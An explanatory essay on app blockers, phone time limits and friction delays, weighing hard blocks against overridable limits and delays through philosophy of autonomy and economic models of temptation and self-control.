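# Digital self-control tools and whether friction respects user autonomy

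## What digital self-control tools do and what autonomy could mean here

Digital self-control tools are programs or settings that help people use a phone, an app or a website as they intend to. They include app blockers, the daily time limits that Apple and Google build into their phones, browser extensions that remove the newsfeed from a social media site, and prompts that delay an app from opening for a few seconds. Many people install these tools for themselves, but for others, especially children, someone else installs them.

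Digital self-control tools respond to a common complaint. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey in which 64% of smartphone users thought they overused their phones, and it traces part of the difficulty to business models that depend on advertising. Platforms funded by advertising gain from engagement, meaning the clicks, time spent and return visits they record. Engineers often train a platform's recommender system, the software that picks what a feed displays next, to increase some measure of engagement, which serves as the system's reward signal. A self-control tool works against engagement by restricting the person it is supposed to help. Whether that respects her autonomy or overrides it is disputed.

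Suppose a woman who has to get up at six decides on Sunday afternoon to spend no more than thirty minutes an evening on a short-video app. By ten o'clock on Tuesday night, she has used up the half-hour and wants to keep watching.

Suppose first that she has set a hard block, which she cannot lift until a set time has passed. The app closes and stays closed until morning, whether she wants another clip or has an unread message from her sister in the app.

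An overridable limit is one the user can extend or dismiss when she reaches it. At ten, a notice covers the screen, and she can stop or tap a button to continue. The notice reminds her of the plan she made on Sunday, but she decides on Tuesday night whether to follow it.

A delay before opening takes effect when she opens the app, so it does not interrupt her at ten. If she puts the phone down and tries to open the app again at twenty past, she has to wait ten seconds. The delay is a form of friction, which means a deliberate delay, extra step or prompt that makes an action slower without forbidding it.

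### The design families

Lyngs and colleagues made the first broad inventory of these tools. In August 2018, weeks before Apple released its own Screen Time limits, they searched the American and British versions of Google Play, Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. *Characterising the Design Space*, Lyngs's detailed thesis chapter on the review, reports that the searches returned 4,890 distinct apps and extensions, of which 367 remained after screening. The reviewers worked from store descriptions, screenshots and videos, so the share of tools with each feature shows what developers offered, not how many people used the feature or how well it worked.

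Features that block or remove distractions appeared in 74% of the tools and took two forms. In 163 tools, users could put an obstacle in front of a distraction: 132 blocked it outright, 23 capped the time spent, three capped the number of launches and five made it load more slowly. In 139 tools, users could hide the distraction, for instance by removing the newsfeed from Facebook or hiding an email inbox. Nearly all the tools that hid distractions were browser extensions, probably because developers can rewrite a web page but can do little to change how someone else's phone app looks.

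The remaining families overlap with blocking and with one another. Self-tracking (38% of tools) records use and charts it, or runs a timer. Goal advancement (35%) reminds the user of her task or values, sometimes by replacing the feed with a to-do list. Reward and punishment (22%) ranges from points and streaks to Forest, an app in which a virtual tree depends on the user leaving the phone alone. Ten tools added real stakes, including one that took the user's money if she spent more than an hour a day on Facebook and another that let her give herself electric shocks.

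Lyngs and colleagues use a model from psychology to explain why such features might help. In this model, fast, automatic processes (System 1) carry out habits, such as checking a phone on picking it up. Slow, conscious processes (System 2) can override a habit, but only if the person has her goal in mind and expects the effort to be worthwhile. The effort seems more worthwhile when the reward is larger and she is more confident that she can hold out, and less so the longer she has to wait for the benefit. For example, a student opens his laptop to write an essay and checks Facebook out of habit. He may know he should be writing but lack the motivation because the essay is due in two months, or the feed may make him forget the essay. A blocker prevents him from acting on the habit, and 73% of the tools had some feature of that kind. Delays were rare, and only two of the 367 tools used them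 as a main feature. This surprised Lyngs, because people's sensitivity to delay is among the better established findings about behaviour.

The most telling count for autonomy is that fifty tools, 14% of the total, made a block hard to lift when the user changed her mind. About half of those did not let her end a session early, and nearly as many required a password or a pointless chore. Focusly, a browser extension, let the user through to a blocked site once she had correctly typed a sequence of 46 arrow keys. Most blockers in 2018 were therefore fairly easy to lift. The thesis chapter treats the exceptions as raising both an ethical and a design question about how far a tool should go in holding people to their past preferences.

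### How limits on current phones give way

Phone makers have since built several of these designs into their operating systems, mostly with a way for the owner to get around them. On Android, according to Google's *Manage how you spend time on your Android phone with Digital Wellbeing*, an app closes and its icon dims when its daily timer runs out. The timer resets at midnight, but the owner can get the app back sooner by deleting the timer in Settings. She can protect her limits with a four-digit PIN, but Google offers this mainly as a guard against other people who handle the device, and it adds only a few taps for an owner who knows the PIN. Focus mode, which pauses a chosen set of apps, has a "Take a break" button.

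Google added a true delay with Android 17. Its *Reclaim your time with Pause Point* presents the feature as a middle way between app timers, which Google admits are easy to snooze, and total lockouts, which it considers not always practical. When the owner opens an app she has marked as distracting, she must wait ten seconds before using it. During the wait she can do a breathing exercise, set a timer or pick a different app. Turning the feature off requires restarting the phone, so there is friction in changing the setting as well as in opening the app. Few people had the feature at first. In August, Android Authority's *Android 17's new distraction-killer is a Pixel 11 exclusive, Google confirms* (2026) reported that Google had limited it to its newest phones, where owners must opt in.

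Apple rebuilt its limits in iOS 27, released in September 2026. The *iPhone User Guide* describes Schedules, which set the hours when particular apps are available, and Time Allowances, which cap the daily minutes for categories such as Games or Social Media. An adult who set her own allowance can raise it by dragging a slider in Settings. The guide's instructions for allowances do not describe what appears on screen when the time is up, so it is uncertain how much of the older prompt remains.

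That prompt was easy to get past. On iOS 26, an iPhone owner who reached a limit saw a message that let her ignore it or add time, as the forum user joshua_tree7 (2026) described in *App Limit bug in ios 26*. To enforce the limit, she had to switch on "Block at End of Limit". iDownloadBlog's *Fix Screen Time App Limits not working at all in iOS 26* explains that this option appeared only after she had created a separate Screen Time passcode. Even then, she could use the passcode to get exceptions. Apple's *Use Screen Time on your iPhone or iPad*, written before iOS 27, lists extensions of fifteen minutes, an hour or the whole day for Downtime, the feature that shuts off most apps during chosen hours.

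A Screen Time passcode restrains a user only if she does not know it. AppBlock's *How to block Settings or Screen Time on iPhone*, a help page from the maker of a blocking app, therefore recommends that a friend choose it. AppBlock says that from iOS 26.4 on, a user who has done this can no longer easily withdraw the blocker's permission to block. A developer's bug report, *iOS 26.4 asks for Face ID instead of Screen Time passcode*, casts some doubt on that, because Face ID was enough to revoke the permission on the developer's test phone. An Apple engineer referred the developer to the company's bug-reporting channel without commenting on the fault. How hard a block is to remove thus depends partly on operating system details that neither the user nor the maker of the blocker controls.

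### Three questions to ask of any tool

Digital self-control tools differ in how hard the restraint is to lift, who set it, and whether it acts before or during use. These differences are a better guide to what a tool does to its user than names like "limit" and "block".

| Tool | How the user gets past it | Who sets it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking session with no early exit | Waits until the session ends | The user | Before use, or during it if the session starts then |
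| Focusly | Types 46 arrow keys | The user | Before |
| Android app timer | Deletes the timer in Settings | The user | During, then before until midnight |
| Pause Point | Waits ten seconds | The user, by opting in | Before |
| iOS 26 limit, no passcode | Taps to ignore it or add time | The user | During |
| iOS 26 limit with blocking on, friend holds the passcode | Asks the friend | The user and the friend | During |
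| iOS 27 Time Allowance on a child's device | Depends on the parent | The parent | During |

The same feature can add more or less difficulty depending on how it is set up. A passcode adds slight friction if the user knows it, but comes close to a hard block if only a friend does. A user who asks a friend to keep the passcode is creating a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts her own later choices.

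The same software can enforce limits that people set for themselves or limits that someone else sets for them. An adult may use Time Allowances to restrict herself to an hour of games a day. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Adds New Parental Controls* (2026) describes parents using the feature to set their children's hours, with suggested limits by age. Those children may never have wanted a limit.

The student's case illustrates why timing matters. Before he opens Facebook, he might remember the essay. Once he is looking at the feed, a tool has to compete with it for his attention, and it also interrupts what he is doing, perhaps a conversation. A tool that acts before he opens the site avoids both problems but hinders purposeful visits as well as idle ones.

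### Two senses of autonomy

People who disagree about these tools often agree that autonomy matters but mean different things by it. In one sense, a person is autonomous when no restraint that anyone has set up interferes with what she chooses in the moment. Isaiah Berlin called something close to this "negative" liberty in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. One reason he gave for keeping this idea of liberty is that people who claim to serve a person's "real" self have often felt entitled to ignore what the actual person wants.

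In the other sense, a person is autonomous when she lives by aims she endorses on reflection. The usual starting point is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which distinguishes first-order desires to do things from second-order desires about what to desire. One kind of second-order desire, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition, is the wish that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When the craving wins, he does what he desires but acts against his own will. Another of Frankfurt's addicts is glad of his craving, and an observer who saw only their drug-taking could not tell the two men apart.

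In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin shifted the emphasis from single acts to the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. On his account, people exercise autonomy over long stretches of their lives. He added that this reflection must be free of manipulation, since a person whom others have manipulated into her values has not made them her own. Dworkin also discussed Odysseus, who used a commitment device when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The ropes take away his liberty, but for Dworkin the crew help him shape his own life by keeping him tied.

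The woman with the video app is in a similar but less dramatic position. At ten on Tuesday she wants to keep watching, but she also wants to sleep, and on Sunday she decided that she would like the wish to sleep to prevail. A hard block makes that wish prevail, so it serves her autonomy in the second sense. It conflicts with her autonomy in the first sense, because it stops her from doing what she chooses now. The conflict is less serious because she set the block herself, but she still can't act on what she wants at ten. An overridable limit leaves her free to choose at every moment, but she may go a month without once doing what she had resolved to do.

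The block does not always respect her autonomy in the second sense. If her sister's message is urgent, reading it may fit her aims better than following the Sunday rule, and the block then fails to respect her autonomy in both senses. The earlier decision is also not necessarily the more reflective one, since she may have set the limit in a fit of guilt after reading an alarming article. Gary Watson made the general point against Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975), arguing that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and that something further must explain why it represents the person's own view. Her considered preference, meaning what she wants on calm reflection rather than what she chooses under temptation, has a better claim to authority than a rule made in haste, but it is harder to identify.

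### Why the plan and the choice come apart

Economists would call her trouble present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to what comes now, so that a later choice departs from the earlier plan. On Sunday, she weighs Tuesday's clips and Wednesday's tiredness evenly because both are days away. At ten on Tuesday, she gives the clips more weight because she can watch them now, while the tiredness is still to come. Economists call people who don't foresee such lapses naive and people who do sophisticated. A naive person expects to obey the notice and sees no need for anything stronger, while a sophisticated person has a reason to give the passcode to a friend.

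She may also keep to her plan but find it hard. Suppose on Wednesday she stops at thirty minutes with no block in place, then lies awake for a while wanting to pick up the phone. The app was on her menu, the set of options open to her at the moment of choice, and turning it down took effort. Strain is the felt difficulty of resisting a temptation that is present, which economists call the self-control cost or temptation cost. The phone's usage report would look the same if a block had stopped her at thirty minutes, although the evening might have felt quite different. A block spares her the strain by taking the app off the menu, provided it is firm enough that she does not spend the time looking for a way round it.

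## The case for removing the temptation in advance

The economist Schelling (1982) remarked in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that he would pay extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected. He knew he would want to watch the late movie and wanted to prevent himself from doing so, whereas an ordinary traveller who expected to want the movie would make sure the room had a television.

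Schelling distinguished problems of self-command from mere changes of mood. Someone who likes silence at breakfast and music at night has no problem of self-command, because in the morning she is content to let her evening tastes decide the evening. The woman with the short-video app does have one, because if she could decide on Sunday how to spend Tuesday night, she would decide differently from the way she expects to choose when the time comes.

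People who defend hard blocks for someone like her argue that enforcing a restraint she chose does not interfere with her, because the restraint is her own act. They also argue that resisting a temptation is a burden even when she succeeds, and that she avoids this burden if she never meets the temptation.

### A restraint of one's own making

Schelling based the claim about ownership on a paradox in contract law, that full freedom includes the freedom to reduce one's own choices. Nobody would lend to a borrower who could not bind himself to repay. Yet the law enforces only promises made to someone else. If a man promises himself to give up smoking, he can release himself from the promise whenever he wants a cigarette. For the same reason, a guest at an American weight-loss farm can't legally bind the managers to hold him there once he asks to leave.

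Schelling saw a gap here but did not ask courts to enforce vows. He thought long-term renunciations were least dangerous when the government did not have to enforce them. A blocking app fits that description because it enforces a vow that no court would recognise.

The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. According to Verbeek (2007), Elster held that a person prefers one thing to another if and only if she would choose it when offered both. On that view nobody can choose against her preference at the time, so once Ulysses hears the song and wants to steer towards it, resolve can't save him and he needs the ropes. This is a very strong case for commitment devices, but it can't explain the strain the woman felt on Wednesday when she stopped without a block, because by Elster's definition she simply preferred to stop.

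Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Elster proposed an answer, which Schelling records in a footnote. Typically one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, while the other is absorbed in the present, and Elster took this asymmetry as a basis for deciding which self is authentic. The woman fits this pattern, since she makes arrangements on Sunday for Tuesday but makes none while she is watching clips at ten on Tuesday.

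Schelling was less confident. His example was Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*, who begs his crew not to cauterise the stump of his leg. They hold him down and do it, and he later shows no resentment. Schelling first thought this an easy case, but then realised that even if Ahab thanked the crew later, it would prove little, because he would no longer be facing the hot iron. He concluded that the self who resists and the self who later approves can both be authentic, and that a bystander who helps one is taking sides. The woman's relief on Wednesday morning is weak evidence for the same reason. People who would trust the choice made in the moment take this argument much further.

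The claim about ownership also depends on how freely she chose the restraint. The objection that appealed most to Schelling was that others could coerce people into "voluntary" self-denial. Employers, parole boards and spouses might start to demand such pledges once they were available. The argument does not apply to a child whose parent sets the limit.

### Arranging the evening beforehand

Most people need paper to multiply 43 by 87, but the answer is still their own. Heath and Anderson (2009) apply this idea to self-control in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*. They suspect that much of what looks like willpower comes from people arranging their lives so that they seldom need it. On this account, a person's will extends into her surroundings as her arithmetic extends onto the page, and a blocker she installs is part of how she carries out her decision.

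Heath and Anderson use the term "ladders" for arrangements that make a wasteful activity harder to start. Deleting a bookmark is a mild example. A more extreme one is Software Time Lock, which lets a user set hours when she can't reach the web. Their argument thus supports both friction and hard blocks, and doesn't establish which is better. Anderson connects this to autonomy on a Utrecht University research page, *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy* (2013). He distinguishes forming one's own intentions from being able to carry them out, which he calls executive autonomy, and argues that outside supports can strengthen that ability. This is close to autonomy in the sense of living by aims one endorses on reflection.

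Heath and Anderson's evidence is suggestive. Students in their first two years of college procrastinate far more than the general public, but this predicts little about how they work in other settings. Heath and Anderson infer that the students have lost the routines and parental supervision that used to keep them on task. They also point out that television stations used to stop broadcasting around midnight, which made it easier to go to bed. Viewers had not chosen this support, and Heath and Anderson admit that praising unchosen supports risks licensing paternalism.

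Duckworth, Gendler and Gross (2016), in *Situational Strategies for Self-Control*, argue that self-control is easier when a person acts early. In their process model, an impulse builds up in stages, and a person can step in at any of them. A student tempted to open Facebook when he should be writing an essay could work in a library without his laptop (choosing the situation) or install a blocker (changing it). Once the feed is within reach, he can keep his eyes on the essay, think about the feed in a less flattering way, or resist the urge. The model predicts that the two situational strategies work better than the three mental ones, because they act before the impulse has grown strong and may prevent the conflict altogether.

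Tests of this prediction have given mixed results. In *Self-control strategies to reduce meat consumption*, Seffen, König and Dohle (2026) cite studies of schoolwork, money and food in which changing the situation worked better than changing one's thinking, but also a meta-analysis on finance and a study of everyday conflicts that found the two about equally effective. In their own three-week trial, 156 German students who wanted to eat less meat received daily tips on changing their situation, daily tips on changing their thinking, both kinds on alternate days, or no tips. The tips raised the odds of a meat-free meal but did not reduce the total amount of meat eaten. Seffen and colleagues conclude that the findings challenge the model's key prediction.

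The trial counts against a general rule that earlier is better, though it fell short of its target of 252 participants and so could have missed a modest difference. It is weaker evidence about hard blocks, because a student who reads a tip about vegetarian restaurants can still choose to eat meat, while a hard block prevents the user from opening the site. The main outcome was also grams of meat, so the trial could not show whether one group found abstaining easier than another.

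### What a resisted temptation costs

The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built a model in which a temptation can hurt a person who never gives in to it. It has two periods. In the first a person chooses a menu, and in the second she chooses an option from it. Each option has a considered value, u, which is how she ranks it when she can settle the matter in advance. It also has a temptation value, v, which measures its pull when it is in front of her. The value of a menu A is

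U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over all the options in A. She picks the option with the highest u + v, a compromise between her considered view and her urges. She then pays the difference between the v of the most tempting option and the v of the one she picked, and this difference is the strain.

Suppose the student can work on his essay (u = 10, v = 0) or scroll through the feed (u = 4, v = 3). If both are open to him, u + v is 10 for work and 7 for the feed, so he works. Resisting the feed, the most tempting option, subtracts its v of 3, so the evening is worth 10 − 3 = 7 to him. If he blocks the feed, he does the same work without the strain, and the evening is worth 10.

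If the feed's v rises to 8, the feed scores 12 and beats work, so he scrolls. He bears no strain because he has taken the most tempting option, but he gets only the feed's considered value, 12 − 8 = 4.

| Feed's v | What he does with both open | Strain | Value with both open | Value with the feed blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Works | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | Works | 5 | 5 | 10 |
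| 8 | Scrolls | 0 | 4 | 10 |

A usage report would show no scrolling in the first three rows, but the benefit of the block is 0 in the first, 3 in the second and 5 in the third. The benefit grows with the feed's pull until it reaches 6, the gap in considered value between working and scrolling. Beyond that point, resisting would be worse for him than giving in, so he gives in. A block can therefore help someone who would never have scrolled nearly as much as someone who would. These numbers are invented, and the size of the strain in real life would have to be measured in the laboratory. A delay would need a further calculation because it leaves the feed available.

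The model rests on four axioms, three of them standard in the economics of choice. The distinctive one, set betweenness, states that a combination of two menus is worth no more to a person than the better menu and no less than the worse one. For the student, work alone is worth 10, the feed alone 4, and the two together 7. Someone who felt no temptation would judge a menu by its best option and value the pair at 10. The axiom follows from assuming that an unchosen option can never make a person better off and can make her worse off only by being the most tempting option available.

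Gul and Pesendorfer contrast their account with an older one, begun by Robert Strotz in 1955, in which a person's preferences change between planning and choosing. In that account, removing an option can never count as a clear improvement, because the later self loses something it wanted. Gul and Pesendorfer's chooser has the same preferences throughout. Even while scrolling, the student would rather the feed had not been available, so a block makes him better off without setting one self above another. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, a later paper (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002), argues that the model also accounts for the reversals usually attributed to present bias.

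This is the most precise version of the case for hard blocks, but it assumes part of what Schelling doubted. The model derives u from what the student would choose if he could commit himself in advance, then uses u to measure his welfare. A reader who thinks the planner has no special authority can accept the algebra and still reject the conclusion that the student is better off.

If only the most tempting option matters, blocking one app helps little when another is almost as tempting. Suppose the student also has a game, with u = 3 and v = 2. If he blocks only the feed, the game becomes the strongest temptation, so his strain falls from 3 to 2 and he gains 1 instead of 3. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might instead add up, making a longer menu harder to resist than any single item. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that set betweenness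 is too restrictive to describe temptation. If temptations do add up, blocking one of several apps helps more than the formula implies.

In the model, an option tempts only if it is available, and the story of the Sirens shows why that can mislead. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a passage from Homer in which Ulysses is told to stop his crew's ears with wax, and to have them tie him up if he wants to listen himself. The wax keeps the crew from hearing the song, while the ropes only keep Ulysses from steering towards it, so he still hears it and wants to go. The formula gives zero strain for both. An extension that hides the newsfeed is like the wax, while an app that stays on the home screen with a dimmed icon and a count of unread items is closer to the ropes. The claim that an unavailable option causes no strain is therefore safer for tools that hide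 the temptation completely.

### The dual-self model

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, reach a similar result by treating one person as two players. A short-run self cares only about the present, while a long-run self also cares about the future and can change the short-run self's behavior at a cost. In a simple version, the cost equals the immediate enjoyment the short-run self gives up.

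The student's earlier numbers still apply. If the feed gives his short-run self an enjoyment of 3 and work gives 0, the long-run self has to give up 3 to get the essay written, which leaves 10 − 3 = 7. If no feed is available, he gives up nothing and gets 10. If the feed's enjoyment is 8, getting the essay written would leave only 2, so the long-run self allows the scrolling and gets 4.

Fudenberg and Levine note that the basic version of their model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. But they argue that the axioms have to be relaxed to explain experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist while their minds were busy with something else. Suppose the feed's enjoyment is 4, and resisting it takes 4 units of effort when the student is rested but twice as much after a tiring day. He loses 6 by scrolling, so he works when he is rested, but scrolls when he is tired because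 resisting would take 8. He can't easily know on Sunday which evenings he will be tired, and a block set in advance covers them all.

Fudenberg and Levine later revised their model in *Timing and Self-Control* (2012). In the original, the short-run self cared only about the current period, so two decisions made at once came out differently from the same decisions made a moment apart. They fixed this by letting the short-run self look slightly ahead. They also added a mental resource that makes the difficulty of self-control depend on how much self-control the person has used recently. In the revised model, a block during the afternoon can also make it easier to resist something else in the evening.

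### Uses that nobody foresaw

A hard block also stops things the user would want on reflection, such as an urgent message from the woman's sister. Schelling raised the same difficulty for legally binding vows. A man who has agreed to a penalty if he smokes may learn that he is terminally ill and might as well smoke, and someone who gave up her driving licence may need to drive in an emergency.

Gul and Pesendorfer's model can't account for this loss of flexibility because it assumes set betweenness, which doesn't allow a combined menu to be better than both of its parts. Their method of ranking menus comes from David Kreps, who used it in 1979 to study the value of flexibility. People who are unsure what they will want have reason to keep more options open, so they may prefer the combined menu to either part.

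Whether blocking the feed is better also depends on how often something unforeseen happens. Suppose that on some evenings a notification tells the student that a friend has posted on the feed asking for urgent help, and that answering has a considered value of 30. On other evenings the feed is worth 4, as before, and its v is 3 every evening. If such posts come one evening in twenty, leaving the feed open is worth 8.15 on average, and blocking it, at 10, is still better. If they come one evening in five, the open feed is worth 11.6, and blocking it leaves the student worse off. With a v of 8, however, the open feed averages only 9.2 even at one evening in five, so a strongly tempted person can miss more of these posts and still be better off with the block.

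Defenders of precommitment reply that a restraint can allow for emergencies without giving way to cravings. Schelling imagined a contract under which a clinic may hold a smoker who screams to be let out. Someone must check why he is screaming, and the clinic may ignore him if he only wants cigarettes. A friend who keeps a Screen Time passcode can make the same kind of check. If the friend lifts the block only in unusual cases, the student gets 10 on four evenings and 30 on the fifth, an average of 14, which is better than under either a block that is never lifted or an open feed.

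That figure assumes a friend who is awake, can tell a real need from an excuse, and does not give in to pleading. A friend who gives in easily makes the feed an option again. Schelling saw the same problem with any release procedure, because the person it restrains must not be able to abuse it. Narrower blocks avoid some of this problem. If the app or her phone allows it, the woman can hide the video feed and leave messages open, so her sister can reach her without anyone's permission. The objection still largely holds for long sessions with no early exit on apps that people also use to reach one another, but it hardly applies to a block that hides a newsfeed until morning.

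## The case for slowing a choice while leaving it open

If the woman's phone makes her wait ten seconds before the video app opens, she can still read her sister's message without asking a friend to lift a block or having anyone judge whether the message is urgent. People who prefer friction to hard blocks argue that a pause interrupts a habit while leaving every option open. They think it serves both senses of autonomy, because she can still do what she chooses now and has a moment to recall what she wanted on Sunday.

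### Interrupting a habit

Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016), in *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, argued for adding a little friction to software, which designers have usually tried to remove. They used the term "microboundary" for a small obstacle just before an action that keeps people from rushing into it. They compared it to keeping a credit card in a block of ice. The owner can still use the card, but while the ice melts she has time to ask whether she wants to spend the money. A microboundary takes only seconds and is meant to shift control from System 1 (fast, automatic thinking) to System 2 (slow, deliberate thinking). Cox and colleagues contrast it with "dark patterns", which steer users into unwanted behaviour by keeping them in System 1.

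Some people build microboundaries for themselves. Office workers told interviewers that they had answered work email on a Saturday night without meaning to. Some had put work and personal email in separate apps so that checking one no longer drew them into the other. They could still read their work email at any hour, but they had to decide to open it.

Most of the experiments that Cox and colleagues cite concern errors rather than temptation. Short lockouts, which briefly stop people from continuing a task, made them less likely to click through warnings without reading them and gave them time to plan. When the lockout lasted too long, people switched to other tasks. On a phone, the other task could easily be a different feed. Cox and colleagues left open whether people get used to a microboundary, and whether it works better when they control it themselves. Gould, Chuang and Iacovides (2021),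 in *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction*, later linked the risks of effortless design to systems that exploit how human attention works.

The argument about autonomy is fuller in the literature on nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options or changing the economic incentives much. A school cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its pupils. Critics object that many nudges work best when people don't notice them, and so bypass their judgement. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, propose that people should learn how nudges work and use them on themselves. Someone who eats too much chocolate spread can keep the jar in the fridge, where the spread hardens, and waiting for it to soften gives her a short time to reconsider. She knows why the jar is there, and she decides how hard the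 arrangement is to undo.

Reijula and Hertwig regard rigid, Ulysses-style restraints as impractical for managing information, since most people depend on digital technology at work. Behavioral Scientist's *Creating Citizen Choice Architects* adds that people may quickly abandon complicated measures. But the claim about autonomy in *Self-Nudging* depends mainly on who sets up the arrangement, so it would also apply to a hard block that the user chose for herself. Reijula and Hertwig count removing options as a drastic kind of self-nudge. Unlike a hard block, friction also gives the user's later self a say in the choice.

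Leaving a choice open is an advantage if a person's long-term plans are not always right. Reijula and Hertwig doubt that long-term preferences are automatically a person's true ones, and they warn that too much self-management can make a life rigid. They borrow from the psychiatrist George Ainslie the idea of a person as a set of competing desires that bargain. A pause gives those desires time to bargain without fixing the result. It still favours one side, because the user delays opening a social media feed, not starting an essay, and Reijula and Hertwig concede that no self-nudge is perfectly neutral. They also say that their examples are untested illustrations.

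Grüning's 2025 dissertation, *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, sets a higher standard for such tools. Its central claim is that effective support must build people's skill at making deliberate choices, which the usual nudges on platforms do not do. It examines one sec, an app that combines a short wait with a prompt to reflect and a button to cancel the attempt to open an app. Users opened their apps less often in field studies, but that alone does not show that they had gained a skill. If the student goes back to checking Facebook on the day he deletes one sec, the app was helping him hold back without building that skill, though Heath and Anderson would still count its help as part of his will.

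### Waiting for the temptation to fade

Besides breaking a habit, a pause may give an impulse time to cool. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish friction that interrupts people on autopilot from friction that lets a "hot" impulse cool. Someone who opens an app without thinking may need only a moment to notice what she is doing, but someone who has wanted the app for half an hour already knows, so a pause helps her only if it lasts until the craving passes or at least weakens.

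If the woman has present bias, a wait could help her even if the clips stay as attractive as before. Suppose she values the enjoyment of an hour of clips at 6 and the next day's tiredness at −10, and gives half weight to anything that is not immediate. At ten on Tuesday, the enjoyment counts for 6 and the tiredness for −5, so she watches. If the app opened only half an hour after she asked for it, the enjoyment would also be delayed and would count for only 3, so she would not ask.

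This works only if she has to decide before the wait. When a tool makes her wait and then asks whether she still wants to open the app, the clips are immediate again and the comparison is back to 6 against 5. A delay like Pause Point's therefore works only if she wants the clips less by the end of the wait. If their value to her has dropped from 6 to 4, she puts the phone down.

A user is more likely to make a calm decision if a setting takes effect later. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment in which people could set daily limits on apps such as Facebook and YouTube, with each limit starting the following day. A participant who chose a limit on Monday was deciding about Tuesday's temptation before she felt it. The same delay could apply to loosening a limit, so that she could always get more time, but not immediately.

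How long the wait has to be is much less clear. Chen and Schmidt make the cooling-off argument but don't measure how fast temptation fades, and half an hour is very different from ten seconds. If a person's impulses also respond to rewards slightly in the future, as in Fudenberg and Levine's revised model, a ten-second delay would hardly weaken them. The woman also spends those seconds looking at a screen that is about to show her the app, which may prolong her craving.

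A fixed delay also doesn't change with her state of mind. She waits just as long for her sister's message as for an idle look at the clips. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) criticizes existing tools in general for responding to how people use an app rather than how they feel.

### Commitment and flexibility

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied a similar problem in saving. A person decides in advance how much her later self may spend. The later self will want to spend too much, but she will also know how badly she needs the money, which the earlier self can't yet know. The earlier self does best to fix the amount if no new information will arrive, and to leave every option open if she expects no temptation. Otherwise, each option she removes protects her from temptation but may also keep her from meeting a real need.

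The difficulty arises because only the later self can see the need. If an outsider could verify it, a contract could release the money only when the need existed. A friend who keeps the passcode acts roughly as that outsider, and friction suits cases where nobody else can check.

How much choice to leave a person depends on how much her needs vary relative to the strength of her temptation. Suppose her need for money now is either ordinary or twice as strong. Amador and colleagues show that the best plan lets her spend more when her need is doubled, as long as her tempted self gives the future more than half the weight it deserves. Below half, she would claim the larger amount too readily, so the best plan fixes one amount for both cases. By analogy, a person who opens an app only to watch clips loses little by blocking it, while one who also gets urgent messages there has more reason to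 keep some access.

This is an argument for flexibility, but the best device in the model relies on a firm minimum of saving rather than a delay. It always includes that minimum, and under fairly broad conditions it includes nothing else. Above a certain level of spending, no need that could arise would justify the choice, so banning it does no harm. The minimum rises as temptation gets stronger. Amador and colleagues reach the same conclusions when resisting temptation takes effort, as it does for Gul and Pesendorfer. The nearest equivalent on a phone is a daily cap that leaves the woman free for an hour and then becomes a hard block.

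The model also allows for waste, where the person can spend more now only by giving up some of her money. A merely tedious wait resembles this. Under the same conditions, waste never improves on the simple minimum, but outside them it can if the need that incurs it is rare enough. However, defenders of friction claim that a delay weakens temptation itself, and the model has no device that does this. Allcott and colleagues leave the choice of device open, and recommend that interventions follow people's long-run preferences while keeping as much agency and flexibility as possible.

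### What a delay does to the student's evening

The student's example illustrates how much depends on that claim. When the feed's pull v is 8, he scrolls and the evening is worth 4, compared with 10 with a block. Suppose a delay cuts the pull to 5. Scrolling then scores 4 + 5 = 9 and work scores 10, so he works, but resisting the feed causes a strain of 5. The evening is worth 10 − 5 = 5, slightly more than if he scrolls and half as much as with a block.

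Now suppose that on some evenings he needs the feed, and that using it is then worth 20. With the delay he waits, goes in and gets the full 20 without strain. With the block he works and gets 10. If the need arises on a share p of evenings, the delay is worth on average

5(1 − p) + 20p = 5 + 15p,

which is more than 10 when p is above one third. The delay therefore beats the block if he needs the feed more than one evening in three.

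| How often he needs the feed | Open feed | Delay | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| One evening in five | 7.2 | 8 | 10 |
| One evening in three | 9.3 | 10 | 10 |
| One evening in two | 12 | 12.5 | 10 |

The threshold depends a good deal on how much the wait weakens the pull. If the delay cuts the pull to 2, an ordinary evening is worth 8, and the delay is the better option once he needs the feed more than one evening in six. If the pull falls only to 7, scrolling still scores 11 and he scrolls as before.

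The sums depend on the assumptions that the wait is no loss to him, that it reduces his urge equally every evening, and that nobody ever lifts the block. They also depend on his leaving the feed once he has done what he came for, which is doubtful. If he stays on and loses 6 of the 20, the delay is better than the block only when he needs the feed on more than five evenings in nine.

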